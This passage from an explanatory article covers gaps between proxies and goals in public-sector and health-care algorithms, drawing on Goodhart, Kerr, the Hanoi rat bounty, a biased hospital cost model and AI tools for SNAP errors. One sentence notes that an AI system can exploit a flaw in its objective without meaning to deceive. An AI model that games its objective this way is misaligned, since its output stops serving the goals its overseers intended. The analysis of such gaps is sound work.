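# Gaps between the proxy an algorithm optimises and the goals humans intend, and how to anticipate them

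## What the gap is and when it can be foreseen

Public bodies and large institutions use statistical models to help decide who receives a service, faces an inspection or pays a penalty. A tax office uses one to rank returns for audit, and a hospital uses one to pick out patients for extra care. The tax staff want honest returns and the hospital staff want healthier patients, but a model can only predict or maximise a quantity that somebody has recorded. Its designers therefore pick one that seems close enough to the goal. The gap is the difference between doing well on that quantity and achieving what people wanted.

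The *intended goal* is what the people responsible for a system want it to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The *target*, or label, is the recorded variable that developers train a model to predict. A model affects people only through the rules, staff and actions that turn its output into decisions about them, and the whole arrangement is a *decision system*. *Algorithmic governance* is the use of decision systems by public bodies or large institutions to allocate help, scrutiny or penalties, together with the rules that bind that use.

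### From goal to outcome

A gap can enter at any link in the chain from goal to target, model, decision and outcome. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical US state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must pass a driving test and a risk evaluation, in which a model estimates the chance that they will have an accident within a year of getting a licence. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences.

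The goal officials wrote down, "fewer accidents", left out another benefit of the old age limit. Parents knew years ahead when a child could drive, and could plan to buy a car or move farther from school. The new scheme takes that certainty away. Accidents are also rare, so the developers use speeding violations as the target to stand for risk, and a teenager who drives slowly while reading messages looks safe. Finally, the training data contain nobody under 16, so the model's estimates for fifteen-year-olds rest on the behaviour of older drivers.

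Next, the state turns the estimate into a decision by refusing the applicants with high scores. But the state can't tell from an estimate of who will crash whether refusal would do more good than, say, ten more lessons. Wang and colleagues make the same point about schools. One pupil may be likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, and another because of failing grades. Both may have the same score, but extra support helps the second pupil far more. Finally, the outcome depends on how people respond to the scores. Some West Dakota families move to richer neighbourhoods because the address affects the score. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the early fall in accidents.

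West Dakota is fictional, and its inventors chose what went wrong there, but real systems have the same links. The project page for *Against Predictive Optimization* lists what developers want to know alongside what their models predict. The lender Upstart wants to know creditworthiness and predicts repayment or future salary. SCOR's insurance tool Velogica assesses life insurance risk by predicting death or the lapse of a policy. Facebook's suicide-risk model predicts whether someone judged a user to be at high risk, and that judgement may be wrong.

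In government, the choice of target is also a choice of policy. Santa Clara County in California has a model, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, that uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year, so that they can get priority for permanent housing. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, call the use of cost an ethical decision that may be justifiable, because people with high costs may also have high needs and the savings can pay for help to others. But young people who cost little now, and may suffer more over the long run, could end up low on the list. Cost is a very good target if the goal is to save the county money, but it may be a poor one if the goal is to house those in greatest need. Nobody can measure or foresee the gap until someone has decided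 which goal counts. Levy and colleagues see some benefit in having to specify a target, since it can force officials to make a vague policy precise.

### Mismeasurement and pressure

Some gaps exist from the first day because the target mismeasures the goal, even if nobody cheats or reacts to the target. In a standard example, a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show who was arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points to evidence that offending and arrest differ in a non-random way, whereas analysts often assume that errors in a label are only random noise, which is fairly harmless. A model trained on a label with non-random errors reproduces their pattern, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

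Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this mechanism can reproduce racial bias on a large scale and is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Their examples come from health care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes one of them, an algorithm that used future cost as a proxy for illness and so gave Black patients lower need scores than their illness warranted. Such bias is hard to detect because the usual test compares a model's predictions with the target, so a model can score perfectly even when the target is wrong.

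Other gaps open or widen under *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system, or the people subject to it, push to improve the proxy. *How to Design AI for Social Good* reports a concern about schools that judge teachers by the share of their pupils above a certain risk score. If the score depends heavily on maths grades, a teacher can lower it by marking generously. The grades may have been a decent guide to which pupils were struggling until teachers' careers depended on them.

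Pressure can also grow while the rules stay the same, if the proxy becomes easier to produce. Universities have long treated publication counts as a rough sign of a scholar's contribution. *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* observes that language models now help with drafting, summarising and structuring, so scholars can produce more papers with less work, and perhaps with less understanding.

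An analyst can find mismeasurement by using existing records to compare the target with a better measure of the goal for the same people. Existing records help much less with a gap that will open under pressure, because they were created before people had a reason to distort them, so the analyst has to forecast behaviour instead. Many systems need both kinds of analysis.

### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

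Managers met this problem long before machine learning. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) collects cases in which an organisation rewarded one thing and wanted another. One insurance company tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the court earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of the 598 incapacity proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Most of the people examined may really have been incapacitated, so this figure does not prove that the fee swayed anyone, but a court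 that wanted a neutral opinion would not pay more for one finding than for the other.

Kerr put much of the blame on a fascination with "objective" criteria. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish may be a sensible way to do so. Kerr also allowed for what he called hypocrisy, where the people who set the reward are sometimes getting what they want, whatever they claim in public. A mismatch between a measure and an official goal is therefore only a reason to ask what the system's owners actually want.

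The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea in the same year, 1975, from monetary policy. Central banks had chosen certain monetary measures as targets because of how they had related to the rest of the economy in the past, and those relationships then broke down most severely for the chosen targets. Goodhart concluded, in a line quoted in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by policymakers who want to use it for control. The best-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

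Donald Campbell, a social scientist who studied the evaluation of public programmes, probably stated the idea before Goodhart. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) developed a paper he had given at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Campbell's interest in participants who exploit a metric from Goodhart's interest in how an inference about a system fails once the rules change, which can happen without bad faith. Campbell's law also covers harm to the activity itself. For example, a teacher who drills pupils for a test makes the scores less informative and also has less time to teach.

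### A general account, and the rats of Hanoi

These laws come from different fields, but John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one mechanism underlies them. In their account, a *regulator* tries to reach a goal by influencing *agents*, which it rewards or selects according to a *proxy*. The proxy then tends to diverge from the goal, which they call *proxy failure*.

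John and colleagues give three reasons why a regulator cannot simply drop the proxy and pursue the goal. Many goals are impossible to observe directly. Nobody can predict all the consequences of an agent's actions, so no measure can account for them all. And a regulator that has to choose consistently between options must rank them, which in practice means reducing them to a single scale. The same holds for machine learning, where designers have to write down an objective function, a formula that scores each option. Oliver Braganza, a co-author of the article, remarked in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that such a function is by definition a proxy for what people really want.

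The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. Higher stakes increase the pressure. In a school, a clear explanation of fractions raises both test scores and understanding, while practice on old exam papers may raise only scores. Once scores carry a reward, people shift towards whatever raises them with the least effort, and John and colleagues observe that actions which serve only the proxy often seem to take less effort. They also suggest that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best action for the proxy is also the best for the goal. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing, though machine-learning researchers have begun to work out the mathematics. None of this requires intent. Peahens that prefer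 large tails select for large tails without planning to, and an AI system can exploit a flaw in its objective without any aim to deceive.

Their leading example comes from Hanoi in 1902. Rats had colonised the city's new sewers, and French colonial officials feared that plague would arrive from southern China, so they offered a bounty on rats. They paid for tails because nobody at city hall wanted thousands of dead rats delivered there, the historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Vann had found the daily totals in a French archive. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, he told Franceschini that they began at a few hundred rats a day in April, then were commonly between 7,000 and 14,000, and passed 20,000 on the highest day. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails, rat farms in the villages outside the city, and a network that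 smuggled rats in from all over northern Vietnam. John and colleagues add that when the programme ended, people released their now worthless rats and the city's rat population surged.

The regulator here was the colonial administration, the agents were the residents, and the proxy was the number of tails. The goal was fewer rats, itself a stand-in for keeping out plague. Both sources of a gap are present. A tail was a poor measure from the first day, since a rat can live without one. The bounty then gave people a reason to breed rats, which made the original problem worse. Paying for whole corpses would have solved the problem of tailless survivors but would not have stopped the breeding. The officials' count of tails kept rising, and they learned of the failure from chance sightings of rats.

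Most proxies do not end as badly as this. John and colleagues use the word "failure", by analogy with market failure, for a divergence that may be partial, and they list several things that limit it. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that nobody can fake them. Others inflate but remain useful. If every school marks more generously, a high grade can still identify the stronger pupil. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some error. Most importantly, the regulator may suffer if it uses a bad proxy. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, so its managers have reason to watch their indicators. John and colleagues expect failure to be more persistent where regulators face few such constraints, as in some social institutions. This is a concern for algorithmic governance, because a welfare agency with a bad target does not lose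 its customers to a rival.

### Known domains

Kerr thought that simple numerical standards might succeed in "highly predictable areas" of an organisation but would displace the real goal elsewhere. A *known domain* is a related idea. It is a field where someone can predict a gap from past records, expert knowledge and earlier failures, even if the people in it are unpredictable. Wang and colleagues argue that no method accurately predicts individual social outcomes, such as whether a given person will commit a crime. But someone who is unsure what a particular defendant will do can still be confident that arrest records will misstate offending, and in which direction.

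Records help when they track both the measure and something closer to the goal for long enough to show where the two have diverged. People who know the work often have information that isn't in any record. In Kerr's insurance company, an analyst with the complaint figures would have seen accuracy improving, and any clerk could have explained why. *Building less-flawed metrics* calls failures of this kind very predictable in modern systems.

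Past failures can help people anticipate new ones because the same kinds of failure recur. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, drew up seven objections to systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, and checked them against eight such systems in use. They found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless their developers show otherwise. The study cannot show how common these faults are, because the eight systems were chosen for their severity and reach and the objections were drawn from past controversies. But the seven objections make a good checklist for anyone planning a new system to go through before building it.

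No regulator can trace every possible action to all its consequences, so it can usually foresee the kind of failure but seldom the particular instance. An official in Hanoi might have guessed that people would find an easier way to get rat tails than spending a night in the sewers, but the smuggling routes would have been much harder to guess.

People who specify or check decision systems still need to know how to foresee a gap at each link of the chain with the records and knowledge available. They also need to know whether foreseeing gaps makes algorithmic governance any safer. It may not, because an agency can know about a gap and leave it alone, especially if the number that looks good is the one it has to report. Kerr noticed a similar problem in firms, which seldom evaluate their new management programmes properly because the staff who would do the evaluation are often the ones who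 introduced the programme.

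## Stating the goal and choosing what to predict

A designer can look for a gap before building a model by writing down the decision, the ideal target and the actual target. The decision is what staff will do differently for a person with a high score. The ideal target is what staff would most like to know about that person when they decide. The actual target is the label the model will learn to predict. If the two targets differ, the designer asks whom the model would rank too high or too low. This requires someone who knows how the records were created, but no data.

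The decision comes first because it determines which mistakes matter. A programme of extra nursing has few places, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it away from a patient who does. In an emergency department, briefly examining someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, but missing a heart attack may be fatal. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, describe a hospital that wanted to check its triage rules. They asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then measured how well the rules caught those conditions. The rules did much better for White patients than for Black patients.

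### Four steps and a table

The *Playbook* draws on work with dozens of organisations, most in health care, and sets out four steps. First, an organisation lists every algorithm it uses or is developing. The list should include simple point scores as well as machine learning, because staff may rely on either for decisions. A senior person, the "steward", keeps the list up to date.

Second, the organisation screens each algorithm by comparing its ideal and actual targets. Finding out the actual target can take persistence. In the *Playbook*'s example, a team leader describes a tool as a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, answers that it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material eventually shows that the tool predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year.

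Third, the organisation retrains a faulty model on a label closer to the ideal target. If no such label exists, it can buy or collect new data. If that fails too, it should suspend the model or stop using it. Fourth, it sets up a permanent team to document both targets for every model, hear concerns from staff and repeat the checks.

Screening produces a table with four columns. The *Playbook* gives these six examples, here in shortened form.

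| Algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for extra care | Health needs that extra care could help with | Total cost of care | Less money goes on Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating, and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
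| Mobility score for hospital discharge | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same mobility is a bigger problem for people with little income |
| Missed-appointment prediction | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some people face more barriers to attending |
| Disease prediction | Onset of a disease | A disease code in a bill | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |
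| Knee X-ray grading | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

The last column is the most useful because the designer has to name the people who lose out. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* addresses the same problem with a single question, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A developer predicting medical costs could answer yes in good faith, since sick people do cost more. Filling in the last column would make the developer less likely to overlook sick patients whose care costs little.

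*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon. It predicted longer stays for patients from poorer areas, which would have directed case managers away from them. The developers caught this and abandoned the model before deployment.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented case is in the first row of the table. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

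Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores, its objective and the patients' later health records. Their main sample, from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in that next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

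The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how many places this disparity affected. They compared a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model would reach that figure, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the tool was built to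 predict.

A second experiment better indicates what a designer could achieve. The researchers trained three models of their own with the same inputs and method, changing only the target. For the patients in each model's top 3%, the table shows their share of all spending, their share of all active chronic conditions, and the percentage who were Black. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

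| Target | Share of total costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and they produce quite similar models by most measures, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The patients picked out by the model trained on chronic conditions account for about a quarter less spending, which matters if the hospital mainly wants to save money. The manufacturer's choice of cost looked reasonable, since saving money was part of the programme's purpose. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, so even a hospital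 that wants to save money might do better to predict avoidable costs.

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but made little difference. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. Practical matters such as where a patient's doctor worked also affected enrolment, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame. Still, a designer shouldn't count on the staff who receive a score to make up for a bad target.

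### The 84% fall in bias

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

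The 84% is a fall in excess illness at equal scores, calculated from the company's records. It does not measure any change in who received care or in anyone's health. The new target also included a prediction of health, so it was likely to do better than cost alone on a measure based on health conditions. The improvement is still real, since the programme's users said they cared about health, but a separate measure such as blood tests would have been a more demanding test.

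In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the manufacturer, without pay, to build a better predictor, and hoped to include it in a future version of the product. The MIT economist David Autor teaches the case, and his lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025; last revised in December), still end their account of it with that plan. Neither source reports that any hospital has used the new target.

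### How an accurate model gets the ranking wrong

Suppose that a unit of medical need costs $1,000 a year in group A and $700 in group B, because people in group B find it harder to see a doctor. A hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000, and its model predicts spending perfectly. A person in group A qualifies with 8 units of need, but a person in group B qualifies only with about 11.4 (8,000 ÷ 700). The hospital will therefore turn away someone in group B with 10 units, whose care costs $7,000, and accept someone in group A with 8.5. Whatever the threshold, people in group B must be about 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as sick as people in group A to get the same help.

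The target can even be right on average for the whole population but wrong for each group. Autor writes the true quantity as *Y*\* and the recorded label as *Ỹ*. The difference *Ỹ* − *Y*\* can average zero overall while being negative on average for one group and positive for the other. In the example, if the groups are the same size and have the same needs, the average cost of a unit is $850, and the hospital might divide everyone's spending by 850 to estimate their need. Two people with 10 units each, one from each group, would get estimates of 11.8 and 8.2, which average 10 although both are wrong.

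Hiding group membership from the model does not solve the problem, and giving the model more information can make it worse. A model given only medical need must predict $850 a unit for everybody, so it ranks people correctly by need. If the developers add postcodes, and the two groups live in different places, the model learns that a unit costs less in some areas than others. It then predicts cost more accurately but ranks people by need less accurately.

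The real tool also passed the usual test, which is whether a model is *calibrated* across groups, meaning that people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this standard the tool was roughly fair, though it slightly underestimated the spending of Black patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

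Mullainathan and Obermeyer adapted Kerr's title to describe such cases as predicting A while hoping for B. Here A was cost and B was need. An ordinary accuracy test compares the model's predictions only with A. It can expose a model that performs badly for a group because the training data contained few of its members, but a model that predicts the wrong target well will pass, and the people running the test may stop looking for problems.

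The check that works needs some measure of B. The *Playbook* recommends plotting people's score rank, in percentiles or tenths, on the horizontal axis and the average of the ideal-target measure on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. The lines should coincide. If they don't, the distance between them at the score where the decision changes shows how much sicker, poorer or more deserving one group must be to get the same treatment. A tax office choosing between predicting whether a return is wrong and how much tax is missing can draw the same chart.

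### Replacement targets have faults too

Recorded illness can also be a biased measure of health. A chronic condition gets into the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care will look healthier than they are. The *Playbook* describes its health measures as much less biased than cost but not free of bias, and adds that even blood pressure is missing for people who never come in for care.

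This objection barely weakens the original finding. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, their true illness at a given score is even worse than the records suggest, and the study understated the gap. The objection is much more serious for a hospital that wants to train a new model on diagnoses, because the model will miss undiagnosed people. The new target may help sick patients who see a doctor but have low bills, while doing nothing for those who never see one.

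One response is to compare the scores with several measures that have different faults. For example, a count of diagnoses depends on a doctor's judgement, but a blood test depends on it only in the decision to order one. If the measures all point in the same direction, as they mostly did in the cost study, a fault in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. A shared fault still could, and all of these measures leave out people who stay away from doctors.

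Another response is to collect the missing data. One organisation in the *Playbook* wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The common approach would have treated everyone without a blood-sugar result as if their blood sugar were low. The organisation instead trained a model only on people who had taken the test, used it to predict results for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk who had never taken one. In early results, the model flagged a disproportionate number of patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. Its predictions may be poor for people who differ from those whom doctors chose to test, a problem common to all labels shaped by earlier decisions. The organisation will be able to check this by comparing the predictions with the results from the kits.

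Sometimes the person concerned can provide a better label. The slides *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, from the National Academies, describe a model trained to read knee X-rays using patients' own reports of pain as labels instead of the radiologist's grade. The pain gap between groups shrank a great deal once the researchers accounted for the model's assessment. The cause of the extra pain had been visible in the X-rays, but a model trained to copy radiologists would have missed it too.

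Designers can also model the error directly. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) notes that even a seemingly objective outcome such as a suicide rate can be systematically distorted, and proposes a statistical model of how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. Such a model makes the designer's assumptions explicit, but it still depends on them, because no one can tell from the records alone how many cases are missing.

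A replacement target therefore needs its own row in the screening table. Recorded illness was a better choice than cost for this programme because its errors were smaller and did less harm to the people the programme was meant to reach. A hospital that wanted to find people with no doctor might have to reject both targets.

### What data scientists do in practice

The screening table assumes that a team starts with an ideal target and then looks for data. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found that teams often start with the data instead. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, between September and December 2023. Participants talked about past projects and then worked through an imaginary one. "Bricolage" means making something from whatever is at hand, and most participants built targets from data collected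 for another purpose.

The data scientists weighed whether the target measured the right thing (its validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what resources it required, and whether it would work in other places. They were more willing to compromise on validity than on accuracy. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One decided whether to continue a project by checking if the model reached 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that accuracy is easier to insist on because it is a single number, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

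When a target failed one of the criteria, the data scientists changed it in one of five ways. They borrowed a target from an earlier project, combined several outcomes, swapped one outcome for another, used a readily available measure that they could check against a better but scarcer one, or made small fixes to a definition. In one of the more careful cases, a participant and a veterinary surgeon revised their definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times, each time looking for cases that the current definition had misclassified.

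Swapping targets carries the most obvious danger. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already in the model. The model could then perform well partly because its inputs and target were nearly the same. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. A less careful team with the same habit would gradually drift towards predicting whatever is easiest to predict from the data, even if users want to know something else.

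Borrowing a performance measure from other research can also go wrong. A team building an essay-scoring tool adopted the most prominent measure in the research literature, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark. Some students would rewrite an essay 30 or more times to get a perfect score, so the team changed the measure.

Only one of the fifteen described dropping a project because of its target. That team's model predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy. Then the data scientist realised that doctors had ordered the tests for people who already looked ill, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everyone. No measure of accuracy in the existing data would have revealed this, and the team could not solve the problem.

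The interviews covered fifteen people recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so they can't show how common any of these habits are. But they suggest that anyone checking a system should ask what targets the team tried before this one and why it dropped them. If the earlier targets were dropped because they were harder to predict, the screening table needs rechecking.

### An exercise: errors in food assistance

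American states are now making this kind of choice under financial pressure. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. The states run it, and the federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. From October 2027, states will pay part of that cost if they have a high *payment error rate*, the percentage of benefits paid above or below what people should have received. According to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026), states will pay 5% of benefit costs if their rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is above 10%. Only nine states had a rate below 6% in the 2025 fiscal year.

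Several states have turned to AI to bring their rates down. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks cases for possible errors before caseworkers approve them. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that gives each potential error a risk score, so workers can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a machine-learning contractor.

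The descriptions of these tools omit the recorded variable each model learned from, which would be the first thing to ask about. They still contain enough for a first attempt at the screening table. The ideal target depends on a judgement about what SNAP is for. This version assumes that a state wants every eligible household to receive the right amount and nobody else to receive anything.

| System and decision | Ideal target | Apparent actual target | Whom it might rank wrongly |
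|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan: which cases to recheck before approval | Any wrong decision, including a wrongful refusal | Inconsistencies in a case that could mean a payment error | People with complicated but correct applications; eligible people heading for refusal |
| Nevada and West Virginia: which cases to check first | The same | Likelihood of a payment error | Households that receive too little, if most errors in the training data are overpayments |
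| Florida: which eligibility decisions to correct | The same | Not public; the state reports its progress as a payment error rate | Eligible people whom the state has refused |

The Nevada row is based on a figure from Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026), which puts overpayments at about seven times as common as underpayments. A model trained on past errors of both kinds will mostly learn to recognise overpayments. It may still find underpayments if they have similar causes, and the state could test this by checking the model's performance on each type of error separately.

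The largest gap concerns eligible people whom the state wrongly turns down. The main error rate leaves them out, as a commentator quoted by Blake pointed out. Suppose that 1,000 eligible households are each entitled to $200 a month. The state pays 900 of them correctly and overpays the other 100, who have complicated incomes, by $150 each. Of the $215,000 it pays out, $15,000 is error, so its error rate is 7.0% and it must pay 5% of benefit costs. If it instead denies those 100 eligible households any help, its error rate falls to zero and it pays none of the benefit costs.

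Nobody has shown that any state is doing this on purpose, but recent events in Arizona make the risk more than theoretical. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* reports that the number of people receiving SNAP there fell by half, or nearly 500,000, after the state tightened its checks. Some had lost their eligibility under new federal rules, and staff cuts slowed the agency down, so wrongful refusals can't explain the whole fall. One mother of four waited eight months to get her benefits back, and a payment error rate would not have counted her as missing.

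Florida's law is worded more broadly than the measure used to track it. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) quotes the legislature's demand for a contractor capable of "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations", which would include wrongful refusals. But the legislature also required monthly reports of the payment error rate, and a contractor who wants to please the state will probably focus on that rate. It had risen to an average of 14.61% through May 2026, but the state didn't sign its contract until September, so the rise isn't evidence against the tool.

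Like the accuracy tests in the hospital case, the early results from the other states mostly count what the tools were built to find. Michigan reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, but has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. SAS reported that its product helped Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments over the first two months. Nevada also says that the tool has not led to wrongful denials or delays, which is the right thing to check, but the claim would be more convincing with figures. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia stress that caseworkers make the final decisions, but the hospital's doctors had that power too.

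Michigan has particular reason to be careful. According to Blake, its earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and a state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence about the new tool's mistakes, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. Those are good candidates for the last column of the table.

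A state could get much closer to the ideal target with information it already has or could collect. Agencies measure wrongful denials separately from the main error rate, so some records exist. A state could also take a random sample of refused applications and closed cases, and ask experienced caseworkers to decide them again without seeing the first decision. It could then train its model to find wrongful denials as well as the errors counted in the main rate, and report both figures to the legislature. Reporting wrongful denials wouldn't reduce the state's bill in 2027, so a legislature that wants that figure will probably have to ask for it.

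## Checking what past decisions did to the data

A court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will come back for the hearing. Clerks record every missed appearance, but these records cover only defendants whom judges released, so nobody knows whether those kept in jail would have come back. A model trained on the records learns only from defendants who looked safe enough to release, yet the court then uses it to assess all defendants.

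*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for the cases earlier decision-makers chose to examine, treat or release. The team that dropped its coeliac disease model had this problem, because doctors had tested only people who already looked ill. Selective labels can make a target misleading even when it matches the intended goal, so a checker also has to find out which decisions produced the records.

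### Five sources of bias

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *target variable bias* for any systematic difference between the outcome experts care about and the label in the data, and describes five sources of it.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the real outcome | An employer uses managers' reviews to stand for job performance |
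| Intervention effects | Earlier decisions changed the outcome | Tutoring gets a struggling pupil through an exam, so the pupil seems never to have needed help |
| Selective labels | The data show the outcome for only some cases | An agency learns whether a child enters foster care only if it investigates the family |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data contain too many or too few of them | Models of re-arrest work less well for groups whom judges often refused bail |
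| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treats a patient because of a heart trace that the model never receives |

Measurement error can affect any label, but the other four arise only where a decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone sees it. A guess doesn't change the number of jellybeans in a jar, so a model that counts them avoids all four. Most public decisions can have these effects, but research often ignores them. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the true outcome, that the model had all the relevant information and that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

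The faults also make each other worse. An agency's staff investigate the families who worry them, so the families with missing outcomes differ from those with recorded ones. If the agency chose families by lottery instead, the two groups would be similar, and the missing outcomes would do little harm.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, cover much of the same ground under the name *target misalignment*, a difference between what people intended a model to predict and what it actually predicts. They also describe a problem that better records would not fix, which is that a decision may serve several goals while a model usually has one target. For example, staff who answer calls to a child-protection hotline want to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model built for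 only one of these may do well in tests but fall short in use.

### When help hides the risk

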